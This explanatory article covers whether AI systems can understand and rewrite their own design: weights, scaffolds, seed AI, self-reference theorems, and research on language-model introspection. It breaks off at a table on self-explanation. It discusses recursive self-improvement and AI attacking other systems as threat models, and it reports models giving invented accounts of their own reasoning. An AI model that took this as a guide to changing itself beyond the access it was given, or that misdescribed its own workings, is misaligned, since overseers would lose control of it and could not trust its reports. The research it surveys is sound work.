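# Whether a machine learning system can understand and reprogram its own design, and how much capability self-modification requires

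## The parts of a machine learning system that can be changed

Self-modification in machine learning is any lasting change that an AI system makes to its own workings. Unlike an ordinary program, a machine learning system gets most of its behaviour from numbers fitted to data, and only a small part from rules that a programmer wrote. The hope of building machines that change themselves is nearly as old as the computer. In 1947 Alan Turing named "letting the machine alter its own instructions" as the means by which a machine could learn from experience. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line to introduce an experiment in which a language model does roughly that. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) traces a bolder version of the idea to the 1960s, when the mathematician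 I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design one better than itself.

How close present systems are to understanding and reprogramming their own design depends on which part they would change and how much they must understand about that part to improve it.

### Inside a language model

Researchers have mostly tried self-modification on language models, the technology behind chatbots and coding assistants. A language model takes text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and estimates how likely each possible token is to come next. To produce a reply, the surrounding software runs the model, picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

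A model's architecture is the fixed plan of how many layers of computation it has, how large they are and how they connect. The plan is short enough that Qwen, the Alibaba team behind the model that Fan and colleagues used, describes the one for its Qwen3.5 27B in a few lines. That model has 64 layers, made up of a four-layer pattern repeated 16 times, and it represents each token as a list of 5,120 numbers, a figure known as its width. Qwen's smaller 9B model repeats the same pattern eight times and has a width of 4,096.

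The plan doesn't specify the values of the weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. "27B" means that there are about 27 billion of them. The table that turns tokens into lists of numbers has 248,320 rows of 5,120 entries, or about 1.27 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, the whole model takes up about 54 gigabytes.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it leaves the weights as they were. Each token enters as its row from the table. Every layer then adds something to that list of numbers, in two steps. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens in the text, and a second block, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each token's list separately. If h is the list, the two steps are

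h ← h + W₁ · a(h)
h ← h + W₂ · m(h)

where a and m stand for what the two blocks compute, and W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, called matrices, through which the blocks write their results into h. The running list h is the token's hidden state. In the 27B model it has 5,120 values at each of 64 layers, or 327,680 numbers for every token. After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state into a probability for each token in its vocabulary. Hidden states are temporary: the software discards them once the answer is complete, and the weights stay.

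The weights come from gradient descent. Training starts with random values. The training program feeds the network a stretch of text and measures the error L, which is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that actually came next. For every weight w, calculus then gives the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error would grow if that weight increased a little. The program moves each weight a small step against its slope,

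w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η as the size of the step, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. Developers later continue with other measures of success, for instance rewarding the model when it solves a mathematics problem. At no point does anyone decide what a particular weight should be, and the procedure keeps no record of why a weight ended up with its value.

The developer then freezes the weights and releases the model. After that, as Fan and colleagues point out, users can change only its prompt (the text it receives as input) by talking to it, and the prompt's effect ends with the task.

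A bare model only emits text, so developers put other software around it to make a product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications. Software that lets a model plan, pursue goals and act is called a scaffold. Some researchers prefer the word "harness", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent of this kind as a language model plus a harness. The scaffold runs in a loop. It assembles a prompt, calls the model and checks whether the reply contains a request to use a tool, such as searching the web or running a program. If so, it carries out the request, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. It may also save notes to a file to serve as memory in later sessions.

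### Which layers a deployed model can reach

The "design" of an AI system is therefore spread over several layers, of very different kinds.

| Layer | Who or what produced it | Form | What a deployed model can normally do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and memory | Developers, users and the model itself | Readable text | Read most of it and add to it |
| Scaffold code | Programmers, more and more with AI | Readable text | Neither read nor write, unless it is a coding agent with access to those files |
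| Training data and training code | People and AI models | Mostly readable text | Neither, outside the developer's own laboratory |
| Weights | Gradient descent | Learned numbers | Run on them, without reading or writing them as data |
| Architecture | Researchers | Readable text, usually short | Read it if the developer has published it, but not write it |
| Chips | Hardware engineers | Physical circuits | Neither |

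A model uses its weights in every forward pass, but the weights are not part of its input, and the pass outputs only probabilities for the next token. For the model to inspect its weights, somebody has to give it the file and a tool for opening it, just as they would for a different model's weights.

The second column is changing quickly. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites Anthropic's May 2026 statement that its model Claude had written 80% of the company's merged code (code accepted into its shared codebase). The figure covers the company's merged code as a whole and doesn't separate out the programs that train the next Claude. Even so, an AI model working inside a laboratory can help change layers that the same model can't change from a customer's browser.

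Most attempts at self-improvement have changed the readable layers. In *Recursive Self-Editing*, Zhang and Li (2026) sort these attempts into three routes, in which a model produces its own training data, chooses the settings of a training run, or rewrites a scaffold. If the weights change at all, gradient descent computes the change. In SEAL, an earlier system that Zhang and Li use as their example, the model writes its own study material and picks the training settings, and a short extra training run then updates the weights. In direct weight editing, the model instead uses reasoning and code to construct new values for its weights, without gradient descent. Zhang and Li tried this in November 2026, as did Fan and colleagues.

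The layers also constrain one another. In Fan and colleagues' set-up, an edit can replace a block of weights only with one of the same shape, because the architecture fixes that shape. Someone who widened a network from 4,096 to 5,120 units would have to pad the old weight matrices or train new ones, because the old ones would no longer fit. Changing the architecture takes only a small edit to a text file, but it often requires a training run as well.

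### Access, understanding and improvement

Arguments about self-modification often treat the power to change oneself as a single ability. It helps to ask three things about each layer.

Whether a system can read a given layer or write to it depends on the permissions and connections its developer has set up. A very capable model can therefore have less access than a weak one.

Understanding is the ability to predict what a change will do before making it. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) offers a useful scale for how closely a mind's representation of something is bound to the thing itself. At the lowest level, the representation only registers what is there. At the second, it yields correct predictions, and at the third, it is good enough for choosing between actions by their results. At the highest level, the mind can start from a desired outcome and work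 backward to the actions that would bring it about. A system that can name the parts of its architecture may still be near the bottom of this scale in understanding its weights.

Improvement is a question about results. Fan and colleagues define it as follows. Let θ be the old weights, Δ an edit and Acc the share of problems that the model answers correctly. The edit is an improvement if

Acc(θ with Δ) > Acc(θ)

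on held-out problems, meaning test problems that the system never saw while it was working on the edit. Without that condition, an edit that merely suited the practice problems would pass. The definition is also relative to a kind of problem, and this matters more than it seems to. As Yampolskiy observes, a gain in one area may come with a loss in another, which makes it hard to call a new version of a general-purpose system better without qualification.

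A system can have access to its own design, understand it, or improve it without doing all three. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code each time they spread, to escape detection. They have full access to their code, but their behavior stays the same, so Yampolskiy classes this as self-modification without improvement. Biological evolution produces improvement without understanding, and Yudkowsky describes it as design-and-test with the intelligence set to zero. Gradient descent is more efficient than evolution because it uses slopes to choose the direction of each step, but it doesn't understand what any weight is for either. A chatbot may be able to explain in detail how attention works but have no way to change its own weights.

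Fan and colleagues' experiment shows the same separation within one family of models. They gave four sizes of Qwen3.5 the same task and tools, including a programming session in which each model could read and overwrite nearly all of its own weights. The smallest, with 2 billion weights, made no edit. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy on held-out problems from 47.5% to zero. In one of its sessions, the 27-billion model raised its accuracy from 57.2% to 58.3%. Access cannot explain these differences because it was the same for every model. The gain does not establish how well the largest model understood its weights, because the model could test an edit before deciding whether to keep it, and a system that tests enough guesses may find a good one without knowing why it is good.

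Self-improvement is recursive only if each improved version is also better at making the next improvement. Yampolskiy illustrates the difference with an optimiser, a program that makes other programs' source code run faster. Applied to its own code, it might gain 20% in speed in the first round, 3% in the second, and nothing after a few more. It has improved itself, but the faster version uses the same methods, so it finds the same speedups sooner and eventually runs out of them.

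### Seed AI

The most demanding form of the idea is "seed AI", a term Yudkowsky introduced for an AI "designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". The AI Alignment Forum's entry *Seed AI* requires that the system understand its own source code, including the program's purpose and structure, and that it be able to rewrite that code while staying stable and keeping its original goals. According to Yudkowsky, the design only begins to help once the system has some intelligence to apply to itself, so it is not a shortcut to intelligence.

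That was a reasonable expectation when Yudkowsky wrote. Soares and Bensinger recall in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that in 2003 deep learning, the training of many-layered networks, did not work, and nothing else worked very well. It seemed that people would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. With that understanding, they could write a small, clean program and leave the hard work of improvement to it. Instead, researchers built what Soares and Bensinger call "large opaque artifacts".

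A trained network looks like a poor candidate for a seed AI because its weights are hard to understand and hard to rewrite. Programmers write source code to be read. It has names, comments and parts with separate jobs, and a reader can often find out why a line is there. Gradient descent searches for weights that lower the error, and does not require them to form recognisable parts. A model that opened its own weight file would see billions of unlabelled decimals. A programmer who alters one function can usually list the others that depend on it, but a change to one matrix in an early layer passes through every later layer and may affect any task the model performs.

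There is some doubt about what counts as the source code of a machine learning system. The training code and the architecture are ordinary text, which current models routinely read and write. If these are the source code, the requirement that a system understand its own source code looks achievable. But the same training code produces a different model when run on different data, so most of what a model can do is in its weights. If the weights are the source code, the requirement looks very hard to meet. Yampolskiy described a version of this problem before large language models existed. A system that improves itself recursively may end up replacing most of its code, and it is then unclear what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Researchers still disagree about whether the idea of seed AI applies to deep learning at all.

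Two claims about danger depend on these distinctions. One is that an AI could attack other computer systems without being able to understand and reprogram itself. Soares and Bensinger make a similar point about nanotechnology, which they think a sufficiently messy AI might "crack" before it could crack its own mind. The opposing claim is that an AI can attack an unrelated system only if somebody has built an interface through which outside input can affect that system, or has trained the AI in a skill that makes the attack possible.

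## Whether a system can contain and understand a full description of itself

A seed AI would have to understand its own design, and some writers hold that no system can do that. The economist Friedrich Hayek made a well-known version of this claim in *The Sensory Order*, his 1952 book on the mind. The blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture* (2020) quotes his view that "an apparatus of classification cannot explain anything more complex than itself", and that a mind explaining itself is a logical contradiction. If Hayek was right, no increase in capability would let an AI system fully understand its own workings.

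However, a system could hold a complete description of itself and still be unable to predict its own behavior from it, because predicting the behavior is harder than holding the description.

### Programs that print and use their own text

A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. Programmers count it as cheating if the program opens its own file. At first it seems that no quine can exist. A print instruction would have to quote the program's whole text, but the instruction is part of that text, so the quotation would have to contain itself. A university course page, *Recursion Theorem*, gives a two-line solution in Python:

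```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a template under the name `s`. The second line inserts the template into itself and prints the result. Python replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of the template, `\n` with a line break, and `%%` with a single percent sign. The quoted copy completes line one and the rest of the template supplies line two, so the output matches the program character for character.

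The template takes up 21 of the program's 40 characters. The program does not need a complete copy of itself because it uses the template twice, once as a pattern to follow and once as text to insert.

John von Neumann used the same method in the late 1940s to design a machine that builds copies of itself. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) describe its parts in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. A constructor builds whatever a blueprint describes, a copier duplicates a blueprint without interpreting it, and a controller runs the two in order. The machine's blueprint describes only these three parts. It doesn't need to describe itself, because the copier gives the new machine its blueprint.

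A program can do more with its own text than print it. The logician Stephen Kleene proved in the 1930s that any computation on a program's text can be turned into a computation that a program performs on its own text. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, states this recursion theorem as follows. For any program A that takes two inputs, there is a program R such that, for every input w,

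R(w) = A(⟨R⟩, w)

where ⟨R⟩ is the text of R. If A compares two texts, for example, then R is a program that recognises its own source code and rejects everything else.

To prove this, let F be a program that takes the text of any program M and writes out this new program: "On input w, run M on M's own text and call the result r; then run A on r and w." Now run F on F's own text. It writes out a program R: "On input w, run F on F's own text and call the result r; then run A on r and w." Since running F on F's own text produces R, r is the text of R, so R runs A on its own text and w.

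Fenner points out that R spends the first part of its run constructing its own text, which it does not have at the start. This takes little time. According to Case, in *My Short Course on Machine Self-Reference*, the running time of R in any natural programming system grows only in proportion to the length of A plus A's own running time.

Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, concludes from the same theorem that any system capable of general-purpose computation can hold a complete description of itself. Svozil notes, however, that no general method would let a system infer its own rules by watching its behaviour. A programmer puts the template in a quine, but there is no reason to expect gradient descent to produce such a template in a neural network. Zhang and colleagues say the theorem doesn't establish that current language models contain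 one.

Chang and Lipson (2018), in *Neural Network Quine*, trained a small network to output its own weights. It could not output them all at once. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) explains that each added output unit needs at least one more weight, so the number of outputs can never catch up with the number of weights. Chang and Lipson therefore had the network take the position of one weight as input and predict that weight's value. This produces the weights one at a time, and only as estimates. A language model that can open files has a much easier route, since its weights are already stored exactly on disk.

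### The argument that a full self-model cannot fit

Hayek's claim appeals to many people because of an argument about size, which runs like this:

1. To understand itself fully, a system needs a complete model of itself.
2. A complete model of a thing is at least as large as the thing.
3. The system has to keep the model inside itself.
4. It also needs other parts to read and use the model, so the model can fill only some of the space inside.

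The model would then have to be both as large as the system and smaller than it, which is impossible. The argument is valid, but all of its premises except the last are weak.

A system can keep its self-model outside itself. Case imagines a robot with a transparent front, standing before a mirror and a writing board. It sees its mechanism in the mirror and copies it onto the board, which can be as big as necessary. It can then carry out any computation on the copy. This also answers a version of the argument in which a machine's model of itself must contain a model of the model, and so on forever, because the drawing only has to show the robot, not the board.

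The robot and the board now arguably form a larger system, which the drawing leaves out, but this hardly matters for self-modification. Zhang and colleagues require a description only of the unit that is to improve, and a robot can improve its arm without describing its writing board. An agent that can describe and rewrite its scaffold, but not the language model that the scaffold calls, does fall short of their requirement, because it can describe only part of itself.

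A complete description can also be smaller than the thing it describes. The quine's template is about half the length of the program. The architecture of Qwen's 27B model can be described in a few lines because its layers repeat one pattern. Weights have no such obvious pattern, but Zhang and colleagues accept that a description sufficient for complete self-modification "need not be a literal, uncompressed copy of every weight".

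There is a limit to how well a system can exploit compression. Fenner uses the recursion theorem to show that no program can find, for every program it is given, the shortest one that does the same job. If such a shrinker existed, one could write a program that obtains its own text, shrinks other programs one after another until it gets a result longer than itself, and then behaves exactly as that result would. This program would do the same job as the result with a shorter text, which contradicts the assumption that the shrinker returns the shortest program. So a system can look for shorter descriptions of itself, but it has no general way to know when it has found the shortest one.

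The premise that understanding requires having a complete model all at once is the least plausible of the four. Nobody who maintains a large program has all of it in mind. If understanding a design means being able to predict what a change will do, a system needs only the facts relevant to that change, and can look up others for later changes. Case cites a robotics experiment by Bongard, Zykov and Lipson (2006), in which robots used models of their own bodies to compensate for injuries that affected how they moved. A robot can do this without a complete model of its body.

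Zhang and colleagues warn, however, that a self-model kept outside the network captures only some aspects of it, so a change that looks good in the model may damage something the model leaves out. Human engineers run the same risk when they work from a simplified diagram.

Two other versions of the argument concern a system's running state. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), a survey, offers a proof that no process can be aware of itself, since it would also have to be aware of that awareness, and so on. It infers that every agent has internal processes of which it is unaware. This is persuasive for live monitoring, because a program that records every step it takes must also record the steps of recording, and will never finish. But the program can stop, save the record and study it afterwards, and a language model's forward pass can be repeated on a copy any number of times.

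*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) argues from physics that any finite self-model treats many slightly different physical states as one, so it cannot determine exactly what the system will do next. That is surely true of the electrons in a chip. But engineers design digital circuits so that one range of voltages counts as a 0 and another as a 1, and differences within a range normally have no effect on the program. A description that is exact at the level of bits is therefore enough to predict what the software will compute. Svozil raises a related worry, that a system may disturb itself by measuring itself. In quantum physics that disturbance cannot be reduced below a certain minimum, but reading a weight file does not change the weights.

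### The size of a model's own weights

The argument about size does have a practical counterpart. The 27 billion weights of the model that Fan and colleagues used fit into a 54-gigabyte file, which is modest by current standards. A language model, however, reads text, and its context window limits how much text it can take in at once. Written out as a decimal, a weight might take about four tokens, though the exact number depends on how many digits it has and how the model splits them. With a context window of a million tokens, the sum is

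27 billion × 4 tokens = 108 billion tokens
108 billion ÷ 1 million = 108,000 context windows

At 10,000 tokens per second, reading all of this would take 125 days, and the model would lose access to each windowful before starting the next. Even a single matrix of 5,120 by 5,120 weights would fill about 105 windows. One row is about 20,000 tokens, which fits easily but is unlikely to mean much on its own.

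A model therefore cannot read its entire weight file as text. Zhang and colleagues give this as one reason current models lack full access to themselves. The limit matters less for a model with a programming tool, which can analyze the file without reading it as text. A disk that delivers one gigabyte per second can read all 54 gigabytes in under a minute. A short program can measure the size of every matrix, list the places where two versions of the model differ, or switch off one component and run the model again to see which answers change. The model then reads only a few hundred tokens of results.

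Human researchers also study networks by writing programs to summarize the weights rather than reading them one by one. The model has to know which program to write, because a summary of 27 billion numbers leaves out nearly all of them, and choosing what to keep requires already having some idea of how the network works.

### What no program can work out about every program

Case distinguishes a low-level self-model, such as a wiring diagram or program text, from higher-level knowledge about behaviour. Examples of higher-level knowledge are a machine's "I compute a strictly increasing mathematical function" and a person's knowledge that they tend to be grumpy in the morning. The low-level model is more basic because a machine can sometimes prove higher-level facts from it. But no method always succeeds, even when the system has its complete description and enough time and storage to work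 on it.

The best-known obstacle is the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever finish. Suppose a predictor could do this correctly for every program. By the recursion theorem, one can write a program that obtains its own text and runs the predictor on it, then loops forever if the prediction is that it halts and stops if the prediction is that it never halts. The predictor is wrong about this program, so no perfect predictor exists.

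Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice proved in 1951, extends the result to any property that depends only on what a program does and that some programs have and others lack. No method can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The proof uses the same trick: a program obtains its own text, runs the supposed checker on it, and then behaves like a program without the property if the checker answers yes, or like a program with it if the checker answers no.

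Rice's theorem and the halting problem don't put a system at any special disadvantage in analysing its own code, though people often take them as limits on self-knowledge. In the proofs, the program that defeats the predictor is a different program with the predictor built into it, so the predictor never has to examine itself. An engineer who applied a fixed method to somebody else's software would face the same limit.

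The theorems also rule out only a method that works for every program, and particular cases can be very easy. The two-line quine plainly halts, and a forward pass through a 64-layer network always ends after the 64th layer. A network with a fixed context window has finitely many possible inputs, so in principle one could settle any question about its outputs by trying them all. For a single network, the obstacle is the amount of computation this would take. With a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁴ possible ten-token prompts. Rice's theorem applies when a scaffold lets the model write files and run programs without a fixed limit, because the whole system is then a general-purpose computer.

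Zhang and colleagues prove, in their formal setting, that no general procedure can decide whether a change to a program is an improvement. Programmers have worked within similar limits for decades by testing programs on samples of input or writing them in restricted forms that make proof possible. A system that required a proof of every change to itself would face further limits, including Löb's theorem, which restricts what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

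Predicting oneself is harder than predicting something else in one respect. Fenner asks students what happens when a program's only instruction is to run itself on the same input. It never finishes, because each run starts another. A system that tried to predict its own decision by simulating itself completely, including the simulation, would get stuck in the same way. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by having their program simulate itself for at most a fixed number of steps. To test how an edit would affect its answers to a mathematics test, a system can simply apply the edit to a copy and give the copy the test.

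The possibility of working on a copy also counts against a stronger conclusion that some people draw from Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that a sound formal system cannot prove every true statement if it can express ordinary arithmetic and a machine can check its proofs. The blog post *Recursive self-improvement is an incoherent idea* (2026) reproduces a conversation in which the model Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasons from this that a system cannot be both the thing being analysed and the framework that analyses it "without remainder". On this argument, improvement would always depend on humans, who can view the system from outside.

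The argument claims more than Gödel's theorem shows. There may be truths about a system that it cannot prove, but these need not be the useful ones, and a person who reasons by fixed rules also has truths they cannot prove. A model that opens a copy of its own weight file is also outside that copy in the same sense as a human engineer. The theorem does not determine whether the model has the engineer's skill.

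### Brains, weights and missing documentation

People have studied human brains for centuries and still cannot explain in detail how they work. This seems to be the best evidence for Hayek's claim that a mind cannot fully explain itself, but rabbit brains baffle neuroscientists in many of the same ways. A rabbit's brain is much simpler than a human's, so if the difficulty came mainly from a mind trying to explain itself, neuroscientists should have explained the rabbit's brain long ago.

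Evolution offers a better explanation. Brains evolved over millions of years as one makeshift change was added to another, and there is no record of their design. Living tissue is also hard to probe without damaging it, and people have no sense that detects their own neurons. Case observes that we notice our inner speech, our mental images and the bodily side of our emotions, but not our synapses. Case thinks this is unsurprising, since we probably descend from organisms that could only sense the world around them.

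A mind without these handicaps might be able to modify itself fairly easily. It could, for example, be made of separate modules, each with source code, comments and test results. A few modules might be trained networks that nobody fully understands, but each would have a label describing what it does and what the other modules require of it. Such a mind could start a second copy of itself with twice the memory storage and compare the two. It might miss some subtle harm from the change, which is a serious risk, but one that any engineer faces when altering a complicated machine.

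Trained weights fall somewhere between the brain and this imaginary mind. They are as badly documented as neurons but far easier to probe. A researcher can copy a network exactly, read every number in it, save every hidden state, repeat a run under identical conditions, and delete a component and restore it. Neuroscientists cannot do these things to a brain. Zhang and colleagues object that weights are continuous quantities, so a network's model of them can only be approximate, with errors that grow over repeated rounds of self-modification. This objection applies to a network that predicts its own weights, as Chang and Lipson's did, but not to a stored file, in which each weight is a 16-bit number that a computer can copy perfectly.

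Perfect access to its weights would be of little use to a model if they contained nothing to understand. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took roughly this view in the conversation about Gödel, saying that a language model that looked at its weights would see hundreds of billions of numbers "whose organization encodes nothing interpretable at the level of concepts or intentions". This is right about what a model would get from reading the decimals, but it goes too far as a claim about what the numbers encode. Later in the same reply, Claude acknowledges that the weights have a meaningful structure, spread across the whole network, which researchers have barely begun to uncover.

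Some of that structure is already accessible with the right tools. Ferrando and colleagues (2025), cited by Zhang and colleagues, found directions in a model's hidden states that separate people and things the model has information about from those it doesn't. Strengthening or weakening these directions changed how often the model made up facts. Because nobody could have seen this by reading through the weight file, the researchers ran the network, recorded its hidden states and analysed the records with another program. A model with a programming tool could attempt the same steps on a copy of itself.

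*Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that today's AIs understand their weights no better than we understand our neurons. It treats this as temporary, and suggests that AIs may become smart enough to understand and edit their weights, or that an AI produced by gradient descent may work out how to build a different kind of AI that is much easier to understand. An AI could take the second route without understanding its own weights any better.

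## What language models know about their own workings

Experiments can test whether today's language models understand their weights any better than people understand their neurons. A model's statements about its own workings could come from three sources. The first is its training data, which includes a great deal of text about similar models. The second, if the model is capable of it, is introspection, which would give it knowledge of its internal states without reading about them or measuring them from outside. The third is measurements the model makes on a copy of itself, as a researcher would, if a developer supplies the tools.

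A language model's answers about itself can look the same whether it examined its own workings or learned the answers in training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that correctly calls itself a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. The model may say this only because it was trained to.

Researchers distinguish introspection from reading by changing something inside a model without changing its text, then asking the model about what they changed. Only an introspective answer will reflect the change. To test whether a model has special access to itself, they ask a different model the same question about it. If the second model answers just as well, the first gained no advantage from being the subject of the question.

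### How a model adds 36 and 59

In the 2025 study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic researchers worked out how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model adds two-digit numbers. They used circuit tracing, a method that approximates the model's MLP blocks with a larger set of units that are easier to interpret, then traces how those units affect one another and the answer.

To add 36 and 59, the model works along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum, with units that respond to numbers near 36 and near 60 feeding units that represent a sum of about 92. Another path handles only the last digits. A unit that responds to a 6 and a 9 works like an entry in a memorised table and feeds units for sums that end in 5. The later layers combine these results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

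When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. The tracing had found no such steps. The model learned to add because adding correctly lowered its training error, and it learned to explain addition from text in which people explain how they do it. Nothing in training required its explanation to match its method. People make similar mistakes, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites a long line of psychology experiments in which people invented plausible explanations for their own behavior.

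A newer model trained on descriptions of the Anthropic study may answer that it adds along parallel paths, but it would give that answer whether or not it did. Other models use other methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix and add by manipulating the helix, similar to how one adds hours on a clock face. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes circular representations of numbers in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. To improve its own arithmetic, a model would have to find out which method it uses.

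### Injecting a concept and asking about it

The addition example shows one failure of self-report, but it doesn't show that models never introspect. In October 2025 Anthropic published Lindsey's experiments on this question, which use a technique called concept injection. For each of 50 random words, Lindsey gave a model the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the word, and recorded the hidden state just before the reply. Subtracting the average hidden state for other words leaves a list of numbers, v, that represents the concept. A program can then add v to the model's hidden states at one layer while the model is busy with something else:

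h ← h + α · v

Here α is the strength of the injection. The prompt told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into it, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the right concept, and answered yes before using the word for that concept. The last condition excludes replies in which the model has started writing about dust and infers from its own text that somebody injected "dust".

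Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and strong ones turned the reply towards the injected concept. For example, after an injection of "vegetables", the model replied that fruits and vegetables were good for it.

A model that always said yes would catch every injection, so the success rate means little without the rate of false alarms. Lindsey therefore ran the same prompt with nothing injected, and across 100 trials none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought. Lindsey also injected the concepts while asking unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, and the models did not say yes more often than without the injection. It is therefore unlikely that the injections simply made Opus 4.1 more inclined to say yes.

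The ability depends heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, just 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection. Even in successful trials, researchers can check only whether the model detected the thought and named the concept correctly. Its remarks about how the thought "feels" may be invented.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model's reply to be an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model normally called the word an accident. When Lindsey had injected the concept of bread into its hidden states before the forced reply, it more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. Injecting the concept after the reply did not have this effect. So the model's answer drew to some extent on its earlier hidden states, even though its explanation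 for choosing the word was false.

### What the replications found

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, repeated the test on models whose weights are public. With 500 concepts, Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in about 39% of the trials that contained one and in none of those that didn't. They traced part of the mechanism to units in the later layers that promote the answer "no" by default. An injection sets off many weak signals in earlier layers that together switch these units off. When they held the units at their normal values during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Models name the concept through a largely separate mechanism, which helps explain why they often notice an injection but name the wrong concept.

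The result also depends on training. Before chat training, Gemma answered yes in 42.3% of trials with no injection, about as often as in trials with one. In OLMo, an open model with public checkpoints from each training stage, false alarms nearly disappeared only after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Training can also hide the ability. When Macar and colleagues suppressed the part of Gemma's hidden state that drives refusals, detection at a lower injection strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

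Other results are much less favourable. Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, found that injections made small open models more likely to say yes to any question, and that this bias fully explained their apparent ability to detect injections. They note that larger models may not have this bias. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, looked for it in a 32-billion-weight Qwen model. An earlier injection raised the probability of "yes" by up to 39.1 percentage points on questions about introspection, and by less than 0.2 points on questions with obvious answers. But on factual questions that the model often got wrong, the shift reached 25.8 points. Perhaps an injection mostly makes a model less sure of itself, which shifts its answers to questions it was already unsure about, including those about injected thoughts.

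Singh and colleagues raise a related objection. In Lindsey's experiment, something was odd in exactly the trials where someone had altered the model's hidden states, so a model could pass by detecting that something was odd without knowing what. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, but nobody altered its hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had passed the original test, often labelled these as injections too. When the models could also answer that the text was responsible, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened.

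This shows that passing the original test is weak evidence that a model monitors its own hidden states. Models may still have access to those states. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a system could monitor its states accurately without knowing what caused them.

In one experiment, a model saw sentences labelled according to its own hidden states and learned to predict the labels for new sentences. A later re-examination found that simple classifiers that saw only the words of the sentences did as well as the model, so the task did not require the model to use information about its hidden states.

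### Information that does not reach the answer

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, tested eight open models with between 0.5 and 15 billion weights. Ferrara altered parts of their computation and asked them whether anything had changed. The score was the probability that a model would rate an altered run as more likely to have been altered than an unaltered one. The models scored 0.5007, almost exactly the 0.5 expected from guessing.

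The hidden states still contained the information. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on those states, could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75% in another. After training on this kind of report, a model correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered runs, with alterations that were not used in training. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) found a similar gap for injected states of pain. These changed a model's behavior, and training could teach it to name them, but asking about them raised the rate of reports by at most 2.2 percentage points over matched controls.

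Model size may explain some of the difference from Anthropic's results, but the layer where the injection is made matters too. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) showed a model nine short sentences, altered its hidden states for one of them, and asked which one. Early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, OLMo 3 32B answered at chance (11.1%), while a probe found the right sentence 98.3% of the time. By the end of its training on text, before any chat training, the model was right 89.6% of the time. When Rubin and colleagues altered the hidden states six layers later, it was right only 37.7% of the time.

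The probe found the sentence 37.2% of the time even in a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. An alteration leaves a trace simply because each layer passes its results to the next, so a model may need to detect only a very obvious signal to locate one.

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this introspection. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) finds that, before answering, models process information about their internal state and regulate whether to express it. It treats this as evidence for a functional kind of self-monitoring. In response to such claims, Singh and colleagues argue that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever a hidden state grew too large could also pass a detection test.

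For self-modification, whether a model's reports about its own workings count as knowledge matters less than how little they contain. Like a dashboard warning light, the reports can be useful either way, but they don't provide enough information on their own to guide a repair.

### Whether a model explains itself better than another model does

If training can teach a model to put its hidden states into words, it may be able to teach the model to report more than that something has changed. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, and compared models that explained themselves with models that explained other models.

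The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B as the target and collected directions in its hidden states and descriptions of what each one responds to, such as "city names". They then trained several explainer models to produce the description when given a direction in place of an ordinary token. They tested the explainers on directions excluded from training and on complete hidden states, for which a good description should predict where in a text the state would be active. The table gives both results on a scale with a maximum of 100.

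| Explainer of Llama 3.1 8B | Match with reference descriptions | Prediction from descriptions of complete hidden states |
|---|---|---|
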